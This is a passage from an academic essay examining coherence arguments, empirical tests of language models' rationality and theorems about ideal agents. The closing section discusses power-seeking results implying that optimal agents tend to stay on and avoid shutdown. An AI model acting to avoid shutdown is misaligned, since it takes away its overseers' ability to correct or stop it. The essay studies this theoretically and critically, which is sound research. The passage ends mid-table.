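Some of the exploitation argument's authority comes from mathematics. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), refers to a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which we can view any agent that doesn't defeat its own aims as consistent in some respect. Thornley replies that the argument requires that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, and that no theorem establishes this. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

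Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with utility functions and don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities and not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also finds that Omohundro overlooks both completeness and continuity in his 2007 derivation.

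A critic who replied to Thornley's post offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. In it, the agent names a price for each move from one state of the world to another. If it would pay €2 to move from slow to fast and €1 to move from fast to middle, it must demand compensation for moving from middle back to slow, or a trader could take it through all three moves at a profit. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The critic agrees, but objects that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is odd, since nobody expects a summary in English to list every assumption.

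A review posted with *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complains that critics attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay never mentions. The complaint is fair about some critics, but it doesn't help the exploitation argument, because the complete class theorem, which the essay does mention, also assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare every pair of options. Both sides accept that completeness is an assumption, and this matters more than their disagreement about what to call the theorems. Anyone who applies the argument to an AI system therefore has to give a separate reason to think the system's preferences are complete.

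Continuity has a different problem. Suppose the assistant considers an order from a supplier under sanctions so bad that it won't accept any risk of one to get a better offer. It will pay €1 to remove a 10 per cent risk of such an order, and the same €1 to remove a risk of one in a million. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The assistant pays a great deal for very little, but it does get something, so the loss isn't guaranteed and this is not a money pump. Since nobody has found a real money pump for continuity, Bales concludes that Exploitability is false or at least unsupported. An office might want its assistant to behave this way. Defenders can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or drop it, since there are formal models of agents without it. Dropping it shortens the list of axioms again and leaves models that constrain behaviour less.

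### Exploitable in principle, exploited in fact

The case for Avoidance rests on the effort to make AI systems capable. Engineers correct costly mistakes, companies keep the systems that perform well and abandon the rest, and AI systems may help improve their successors. Arbital notes that none of this requires anyone to care about the axioms. Someone only has to notice the $150 spent on taxis and stop the spending.

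Bales doubts that the pressure against exploitation applies to every violation of the axioms. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. The boards presumably lose little from this, or gain more from voting than they lose. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it, and is in a position to do so. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against exploitation. A supplier can cheat an ideally rational buyer by giving a false delivery date, and in practice people take advantage of each other far more often through false information, superior knowledge or threats than through cyclic preferences.

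Removing inconsistencies also has costs. Suppose the assistant places 10,000 orders a year, and once a year a broker exploits a cycle in its preferences to take €30 before the office notices. If the office checks every order for cycles at one cent each, it spends €100 a year to prevent a €30 loss. It might do better to spend that money on more accurate delivery forecasts. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail. Bales thinks a defender can reply that AI systems will approximate it, but the defender would then have to specify in what respect.

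The balance may differ for widely used AI systems. A broker with access to the same model can take time to search for cycles, then exploit every office that runs it with the ones that work. If 1,000 offices each lose €30 a year, a single correction by the developer saves €30,000 a year. Bales notes that an adversary with a system's source code might find some forms of exploitation easier. The pressure should therefore be strongest against schemes that are easy to run and repeat on widely used systems, and weak against inconsistencies that only an unusual series of offers would reveal.

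Gustafsson's conclusion doesn't depend on how likely a money pump is, because he holds that whether an agent is rational can't depend on the situations it happens to encounter. If his argument succeeds, it supports a norm of rationality but not a prediction that AI systems will meet it, because actual losses are what give developers a reason to change a system.

Some defenders make a weaker claim from the start. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there will be some pressure towards coherence, and denies that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. Grace (2021) defends a similar claim about goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Bales himself concludes that AI systems will tend to become more like agents that no one can exploit, especially in common situations and where exploitation is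 a serious risk.

This weaker claim seems right, and it would imply a form of choice agreement. When others can profit repeatedly from an inconsistency, the system would tend to choose as some consistent agent does. That might be enough to conclude whether brokers can drain an office's budget, but not to draw conclusions about a rare decision in which nobody is trying to exploit the system.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

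Even if capable systems maximise expected utility, this may not tell us how they behave. For example, the assistant that paid €3 to end up with the slow offer again maximised its utility if its utility function gives 1 to the complete history in which it swaps slow for fast, fast for middle and middle for slow, paying each time, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any behaviour, including random orders. Bales concludes that Informativeness is false "in the most extreme way possible", because learning that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility rules out no behaviour.

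The triviality objection is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because the two treat outcomes differently. Thornley fixes the outcomes first, such as an order with the clean supplier, and asks about the agent's preferences over them. The objection lets the analyst redescribe the outcomes after seeing what the agent did. This is the same relabelling that could make transitivity empty, applied to whole histories. Both approaches create a problem for the exploitation argument. If outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour counts as a violation and nobody can show that the assistant lost anything. If outcomes are narrower, the assistant can lose, but someone has to justify the claim that it cares only about those outcomes.

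Defenders choose the narrower outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his decisions must fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that has a budget for faster delivery and wants only to save as many days as possible. Suppose it pays €6 to get one order a day sooner but declines to pay €2 to do the same for another. Reversing both decisions would save the same number of days and leave €4 to spend on saving more. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) similarly considers only values that concern the state of the world at a final time. Under that restriction, paying to go round in a circle is simply a loss.

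These results have content because they could be false of a given agent. But they depend heavily on the restriction on the utility function. The office can't tell whether the assistant's price per day is €1 or €100 just from knowing that the price is consistent. Bales adds that the analyst must restrict the agent's probabilities too, since a strange enough belief can also rationalise almost any choice.

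The conclusions that worry people about advanced AI depend on such restrictions. Bales describes a utility function that gives one unit for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time. Because this goal is never satisfied, a system with it would plausibly seek resources and try to survive. An agent that wants only to win its current game satisfies the axioms equally well, but has much less reason to do either. The relevant evidence is therefore about which goals training produces. Bales suggests looking for it in present techniques, or in a general tendency towards simple goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also consider expected utility only weakly informative about AI behaviour, recommend studying the mechanisms inside systems and the economic and evolutionary pressures on them.

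### Whether rationality grows with capability

Exploitation by traders is only one pressure that might make systems more rational. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger considers the broader thesis that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, whatever they were like at first. Krueger's test case is a program that learns to classify examples. Some examples are ambiguous, so the program can't reach perfect accuracy by making better predictions, but it could if someone changed the test data to contain only one class. An agent that wanted accuracy above all would try to cause that change. Typical learning programs don't seem to, even when they have the opportunity. According to a strong form of the thesis, they would start trying if they had enough capacity and were under enough pressure to perform.

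One reason to believe the thesis is that a capable agent can inspect and correct its own reasoning. A reply to Krueger's post describes a hypothetical agent that is rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to give the successor the same certainty, because it expects any intelligent agent to work out for itself whether 51 is prime. The mistake would then disappear in one generation.

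Cyclic preferences are harder to remove in this way. Suppose the assistant prefers slow to middle, middle to fast and fast to slow, and it designs a successor with the transitive ranking slow, middle, fast. The successor will pay to exchange fast for slow, but the assistant prefers fast to slow, so by its own preferences the successor is paying for something worse. Bales points out that this problem arises for any agent that cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about. Removing any other preference in the cycle creates a similar problem. The assistant may still judge the change worthwhile if it expects to meet many brokers, but reflection alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

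Krueger suspects that the strong thesis is wrong. Designers can give a system a short horizon or a fixed and inaccurate model of its environment, and the system may not get past such limits by improving itself. Krueger compares this to adding 1 to a whole number, which never produces an infinite number however often it is repeated. Random changes and selection might still take systems past limits that deliberate self-improvement wouldn't. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and holds that deep learning is unlikely to produce maximisers of a single utility function, since neither humans nor other animals are like that. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, so its preferences have more ways to conflict.

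According to another reply to Krueger's post, even a 1 per cent chance that the thesis is true would justify most of the precautions it suggests. That is reasonable advice for designers of safeguards, who have to plan for unlikely dangers, but a transfer argument needs the thesis to be much more likely than that.

If convergent rationality were true, it would give the direction in which AI systems change as they become more capable. Krueger writes as though each agent had a single level of rationality, but doesn't believe this. The most defensible version of the thesis therefore uses the partial order of agents, on which more capable systems improve on some indices of consistency and get worse on none. Researchers would have to measure systems to find out whether this happens.

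### What a weaker observer can expect

Another defence is that we should ignore the inconsistencies capable systems have. Arbital concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, but claims that humans won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence by a sufficiently optimised agent. If a violation is simple enough for us to foresee, the agent can foresee it too, and if it does enough damage to interest us, it is worth the agent removing it. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts this but denies that it shows the agent has goals in any interesting sense.

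For example, a chess novice watching a grandmaster can't predict the next move, and any specific mistake the novice expects is probably not a mistake. The novice's best model may be that the grandmaster will play well. That model is still useful, because the novice can infer from it that the grandmaster will probably win if the two play.

If the defence succeeds, it establishes choice agreement relative to an observer. Unlike with the other relations, the same system can resemble the ideal agent for one observer and not for another. An office manager who has never tested the purchasing assistant may have no better guess than that it will choose the best offer. An engineer who has run a few trials knows that it favours the first offer in the list, and can predict a mistake whenever the best offer comes last. The defence therefore doesn't apply to a system with faults that its testers already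 know how to produce. Arbital restricts it to highly optimised agents and allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that don't harm the agent, or systems that get their power from sheer computation and can't improve themselves.

The novice also knows what the grandmaster wants, because the rules of chess define winning. If we don't know a system's goal, we can predict very little from the assumption that it will choose well, for the reason given in the triviality objection.

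A last difficulty is the step from "we can't predict a specific violation" to "we should reason as if there were none", which Arbital itself lists as a possible loophole. Suppose an assistant takes a worse offer in 5 per cent of its orders, independently and with no detectable pattern. The best prediction for any single order is that the assistant will choose correctly, so an office that models it as an ideal buyer will be right about 95 per cent of individual orders. But the probability that the assistant makes no mistake in 100 orders is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the office would almost certainly be wrong if it used the same model to conclude that all 100 would be correct.

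## How far language models conform to rational choice theory in tests

If competition or growing capability makes AI systems more coherent, tests should show it. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have given language models many tests first designed for people. Most of these tests treat a model under one set of instructions as the agent. The model answers with a letter or a pair of numbers and has no search tool, no record of earlier orders and no money to spend. A good result is therefore evidence about one component of a deployed system like the purchasing assistant.

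Experiments so far support the claim that a language model can score well on average when tested in one format. They offer much less support for two separate claims, that the model can keep its preferences when the format changes and that it can act on those preferences when given a task.

### Average scores in a fixed format

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. When one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and measured how often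 it also preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent of sets, and the other eleven models did so in more than 95 per cent, with a highest score of 100 per cent. Choosing at random between the first and third portfolios would give a score of 50 per cent.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used much more varied options. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The larger the model, the better this function predicted its choices and the rarer cycles became. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin-tossing. The utility that larger models gave to a lottery also came closer to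 the expected utility of its outcomes, which is relevant to independence as well as transitivity.

These results support axiom matching for transitivity, and to a lesser extent for independence, over the options that the researchers chose. The cycle rate depends on which options are tested. If three options had the same utility, a model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles a quarter of the time, however well it ranked everything else. An office that uses a model to compare nearly identical supplier offers should therefore expect more cycles than the researchers found with options as different as kayaks and asteroids.

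In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that generated reasoning text before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. They call it "fundamentally ungrounded" to deploy models in economic settings without this reasoning. That seems too strong, since most of Buchanan and Foster's models had hardly any preference cycles even though none of them reasoned first.

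Some results that look like greater rationality only reflect different attitudes to risk. Tak and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, switched from a sure payment to a gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure payment. The axioms don't require this, because an ideal agent can dislike risk. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models all disliked risk to some degree, which isn't evidence for or against their rationality.

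The same small model strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds. Naudé had suggested that AI agents might lack this human aversion to unknown odds, but this one showed it. A single such choice doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because the model might believe that the unknown chance of winning is below one half. The model would violate them if it also strictly preferred the known odds when the opposite outcome won the prize, since the two unknown chances can't both be below one half.

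Average scores become harder to interpret as a test covers more domains. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, assess models in six: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective rationality. They report high rationality overall, especially in larger models, and better results in realistic scenarios than in abstract ones. But each domain has its own standard. In psychology, the model fills in questionnaires about how much it reflects and enjoys thinking, so the score measures how the model describes itself. In game theory, a model scores higher the more often it defects in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In collective rationality, it scores higher the more a group of its copies earns when the game has no fixed end, which rewards cooperation.

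A model that always cooperated would therefore score badly in one domain and well in another. Both standards are defensible, because cooperation can be an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. But the average of the two scores does not measure agreement with any single ideal agent, so a high overall score supports none of the similarity relations. A score on one task can support choice agreement on that task.

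### What a forced choice leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues' prompt tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B". They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and found that larger models chose the same option more consistently when they repeated a question and varied its presentation. But this format gives the model no way to express a preferential gap, and such a gap would violate completeness. An assistant with a preferential gap between a clean supplier and a cheap one still has to answer with a letter, which the researchers then count as a preference.

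Repeating the question helps only partly. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and combine the answers. If a model picks each option half the time, it may be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or always pick whichever option comes first, which gives exactly 50 per cent when the two orders are combined.

Buchanan and Foster define completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the permitted letters. Most models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. This measures whether a model keeps to the answer format, so a model with many preferential gaps could score 1.000 by guessing among the permitted letters. When a model scores lower, some of the missing probability may belong to formatting marks such as asterisks, which carry no information about preferences.

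Models don't always accept the format. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. They therefore add a probability α that the choice is a coin toss, so that the chance of picking i over j becomes

p = α/2 + (1 − α)·s,

where s is the chance of picking i when the model isn't tossing a coin. Suppose a model picks the clean supplier 80 per cent of the time. It may have a moderate preference with α = 0 and s = 0.8, or it may always pick the clean supplier when it compares the two (s = 1) but toss a coin in 40 per cent of cases. One percentage can't distinguish these.

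A small discount can test whether the assistant is indifferent between two offers or has a preferential gap. Suppose it splits evenly between the clean supplier and the cheap one, but when two clean offers differ only by €1 in price, it takes the cheaper one 95 per cent of the time. If a single utility function with softmax noise explains its choices, the clean and cheap offers have equal utility, so taking €1 off the clean offer should raise its share against the cheap one from 50 to 95 per cent. If the split stays near 50 per cent whichever offer gets the discount, the assistant probably has a gap. The analyst should run the test with the offers in both orders, to rule out a habit of picking the first one.

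Without such a test, a list of axioms for a model that answered only forced choices should mark completeness as "imposed by the format". This matters for deployment because the purchasing assistant may also be able to ask the office manager. A model that always picks an option in tests might ask the manager instead, and its forced choices would then be a poor guide to which orders it places.

### Stability when the presentation changes

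*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to give a language model an Afriat score, and it found that the score depended on wording. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices, 25 times in a row. Depending on the version, the goods were either two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

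They then changed the presentation in two ways. In the first, they stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left every budget the same. In the second, the model chose among eleven listed bundles instead of dividing the points freely. The average Afriat scores were:

| Goods | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, eleven bundles |
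|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard wording, the model scored higher than people in every domain, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs contained no violation. Its scores fell sharply in both variations, while people's scores fell less. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had almost no effect on the scores of valid answers, so the violations came mainly from how the model handled an unfamiliar presentation, not from random sampling.

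A high Afriat score can also come from a very simple rule. An agent that always spends half its points on each good scores exactly 1, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities at any prices. In the standard wording, GPT-3.5 responded more strongly to prices than this rule does, though the score alone wouldn't show that. Under the utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted for food, if one good costs twice as much as the other, GPT-3.5 buys about a quarter as much of it, whereas equal spending would give half as much.

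GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so these numbers are of historical interest. Andrews reviews the later work in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). He points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might find more violations. He also reports a 2025 experiment by Wen in which a model complied with GARP substantially less when it was given a role, such as biotechnology expert or economist. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

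Under that advice, the instructions are part of the agent, so a new role creates a new agent. This is reasonable for roles, because a biotechnology expert may have a reason to choose differently from an economist. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' two price formats, because writing a price the other way round gives nobody a reason to want different food.

Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They fitted utilities in seven languages, with different question phrasings and option labels, with altered punctuation and spelling, and with long software logs placed before the question. The utilities correlated strongly in every comparison, which is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

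Even when the utilities from two wordings correlate strongly across a whole ranking, many close options can switch order. If the correlation is 0.95 and the utilities are normally distributed, about 10 per cent of all pairs switch order between the wordings. For two outcomes only a tenth of a standard deviation apart under one wording, the chance of a reversal is about 41 per cent. A high correlation is therefore evidence that choices agree between wordings for pairs that lie far apart, where the preference is often obvious without a test.

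Order effects show the same pattern. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios. An unbiased model would split the probability evenly between them, but nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95 per cent on average. As Buchanan and Foster note, this does no harm when the portfolios are identical. But two suppliers' offers usually differ a little, so the same bias could lead a model to choose the worse one.

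Their high transitivity scores come after a correction for this bias. They show every pair in both orders and average the two results, which cancels any constant bonus for position. The agent that passes the test is therefore a model that sees each pair in both orders. The assistant described earlier takes the discount offer 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. After the correction, it has a clear preference for the discount offer, but an office that shows it each list once gets the biased choices. The office could imitate the correction by asking again with the list reversed. Asking three times in the same order and taking the majority would make the bias worse, because voting reduces random errors but amplifies systematic ones. The assistant would then take the discount offer 99 per cent of the time when it comes first and 18 per cent when it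 comes second.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio, worse than both of the others in return and in risk, which an ideal agent would ignore. This requirement is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which concerns lotteries. Their index is 1 if the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stay the same. The models' scores ranged from 0.122 (Gemma 4) to 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B). A score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, as they would if a model that had chosen one portfolio 94 per cent of the time began to choose the two equally often.

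In most cases the ranking of the two portfolios stayed the same and only the strength of the preference changed, so Buchanan and Foster expect visible harm only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. This is somewhat reassuring at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the option with the highest score. With ordinary sampling, however, the strength of the preference determines how often the model takes the worse option, so a supplier might gain orders by listing a deliberately bad offer next to a good one.

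Newer models still choose inconsistently when values conflict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports tests of five models on twelve sets of moral choices, one for each combination of six levels of severity and two orders of presentation. A model passed a test if a single ranking of moral principles explained its majority choices in that set. The models passed 36 of the 60 tests, and none passed all twelve of its own. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten. When models also had to make each choice at least 90 per cent of the time, they passed only eight tests, six of them by GPT-5.2. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the severity of a harm, unlike the order of the options, can be a reason to rank principles differently.

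Models' beliefs are also sensitive to presentation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events defined by stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. An assistant might therefore rank outcomes consistently and still order from the wrong supplier, because its estimate of the probability of late delivery changed with the supplier's advertising.

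There is some evidence that measures of incoherent belief predict accuracy. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues found in 2025 that models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. An index of rationality needs this kind of validation, though this finding covers forecasts and not purchases.

### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities by assuming that each model has one ranking and that inconsistent answers are noise around it. Chawla and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and every model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

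The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it must pick a over c at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. Softmax agents always satisfy this, as does any agent with one utility per option and independent noise drawn from the same distribution for each. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short and compared the result with simulated data from a single noisy ranking. Nearly every combination of model and task deviated too much for chance to explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so presentation effects can't fully explain them.

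This property is much stronger than the absence of cycles. For example, a model that picks a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 80 per cent and a over c 60 per cent violates the property, but its majority choices contain no cycle. So Chawla and colleagues' result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare in large models.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't necessarily refute the utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their function gives every outcome its own variance and can violate the condition itself. Suppose a, b and c have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The function then predicts that the model picks a over b 92 per cent of the time, b over c 63 per cent and a over c 74 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 92 per cent,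 the larger of the other two.

Genuine preference cycles show that a utility model does not fit, because no set of mean utilities can produce them. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

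Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws one each time it answers. A statistical model with this structure often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied with the task. Gemma 4 31B, for example, needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task. Better prediction doesn't prove that the rankings exist inside the network. The researchers mention two other possible causes: comparing options on several dimensions at once and noise that is correlated between options.

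If a model answers by drawing a preference ranking at random, it matters when it draws a new one. Suppose there are three equally likely rankings, a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and a broker offers to swap b for a, then a for c, then c for b, for a negligible fee each time. An assistant that kept one ranking for the whole conversation would reject one of these swaps, whichever ranking it had drawn. An assistant that drew a new ranking for every question would accept each swap with a probability of 2/3, and all three with a probability of 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Each of its answers would match some ideal buyer's, but no single ideal buyer would accept all three swaps.

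*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies a setting closer to delegation, in which a model reads a person's description of what they want and turns it into numerical judgements for another program to use. It tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce the averages of these judgements, and finds that none can. Because the test uses averages, taking more samples from the model would not remove the inconsistency.

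### From stated preferences to action

A consistent ranking matters more if the model acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether each model named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time, but naming a painting is still answering a question about preferences rather than acting on them. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors on the models' internal activations and found that these could recover the utilities, more accurately in larger models. This is relevant to whether a model resembles a rational agent internally, but an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use when it chooses.

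Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They took seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, so the models looked very coherent in the usual format.

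Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which version was better without seeing the outcomes. An agent that cared about these outcomes and believed that effort could win the competition should have worked harder for the ones it preferred.

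The versions with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is consistent with chance and means any average effect is small. The judges could detect differences in quality, since the versions produced when Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Attaching a harmful cause to the competition reduced the win rate to 40.5 per cent, compared with a prompt that named no cause.

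The models may care about the outcomes but treat the quality of their work as a separate duty, just as a good translator works equally carefully whatever the sponsor does with the money. The drop in quality when the sponsor funded harmful causes is some evidence against this explanation. It is not conclusive, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the drop may reflect that training more than any weighing of consequences.

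Other kinds of action may follow stated preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The safest reading is that fitted utilities are evidence of choice agreement on questions like those used to fit them, and perhaps in advice, but not in how hard a model works. A transfer argument needs different evidence to conclude that a model will work to bring about an outcome it says it prefers.

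Most office tasks come with a goal in the instructions, so it may matter more whether a model pursues the goal it is given. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards that goal. They distinguish it from task success, which they think reveals more about capability. A weak model using all its capabilities can fail at a task that a strong model completes using only some of its own. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that require several capabilities at once, and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

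Suppose that in separate tests the purchasing assistant reads prices correctly 98 per cent of the time and delivery dates 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and it uses both skills on every order, it should get both right for about 93 per cent of orders. If it manages only 80 per cent, it is doing worse than those skills allow. It may sometimes fail to check the date even though it can. Or combining the two skills may be a third skill that neither test measured, in which case the assistant is less capable than it seemed but no less goal-directed. The office could distinguish these explanations by explicitly telling the assistant to check both before ordering. If the figure then rises to 93 per cent, the assistant could already combine the two skills.

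A fully goal-directed assistant might still be far from the ideal agent in other respects. Everitt and colleagues' measure tests none of the four axioms, and it compares a model's performance with what that model could do, so an unskilled model can score as well as a highly skilled one. The measure comes closest to testing near-optimality, but its standard is the best use of the model's own abilities rather than the best available option. A high score would support the prediction that the assistant tries to find a cheap part by Friday when instructed to, but it wouldn't support any prediction about what the assistant does in situations its instructions don't cover.

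## Which results about ideal agents survive when optimality is relaxed

A purchasing assistant's instructions may well not cover what to do if it is ordered to stop halfway through a purchase. Theorists have proved several results about what an ideal agent does in such a case. Some imply that the agent tends to avoid shutdown, while another implies that it willingly leaves the decision to a human. No deployed system is exactly optimal, so a result is useful here only if its proof still works when optimality is replaced by a weaker property.

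### Counting the outcomes that require staying on

Suppose the assistant can either accept a shutdown or stay on and order from the clean supplier, the cheap one or the fast one. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal agent stays on in the other 18, or 3/4 of the total.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results about which actions tend to be optimal in Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. For any reward function, the paper considers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative is.

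"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the reward an optimal agent could expect on average across many reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among three other outcomes, and the rewards for all four are independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the other three outcomes is worth 3/4. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent takes nothing from anyone.

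The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Patience matters because the extra outcomes available by staying on may be several steps away. If staying on leads first to a single waiting state, an agent that cares only about the next step compares that state with shutdown. Symmetric rewards favour neither, so the agent stays on half the time, even though it is optimal by its own standard.

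Researchers disagree about whether such theorems teach us anything about real systems. Critics say that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation. They compare such a policy to a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. They object less to simplification in general than to the assumption of unlimited computation, which they say makes the model's predictions apply to something other than real systems.

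Defenders reply that it makes sense to solve the easier problem first and then ask whether the same reasons apply to weaker agents. People can see without computing an optimal policy that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it is still running, and a capable system could presumably see this too. This is a good reply to the complaint about computation, but it depends on the assumption that the system chooses its actions for their outcomes. That assumption needs separate support, and later work on the theorem made it explicit.

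### Retargetable choosers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with retargetability. Their decision-maker is any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. It is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if some swap of rewards turns every setting in which it favours shutdown into one in which it favours staying on. If three such swaps never lead to the same setting, then across the possible reassignments of the rewards, the decision-maker favours staying on at least three times as often as it favours shutdown.

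Many poor decision-makers have this property. The table gives the average probability of staying on over the 24 assignments.

| How the agent chooses | Stays on |
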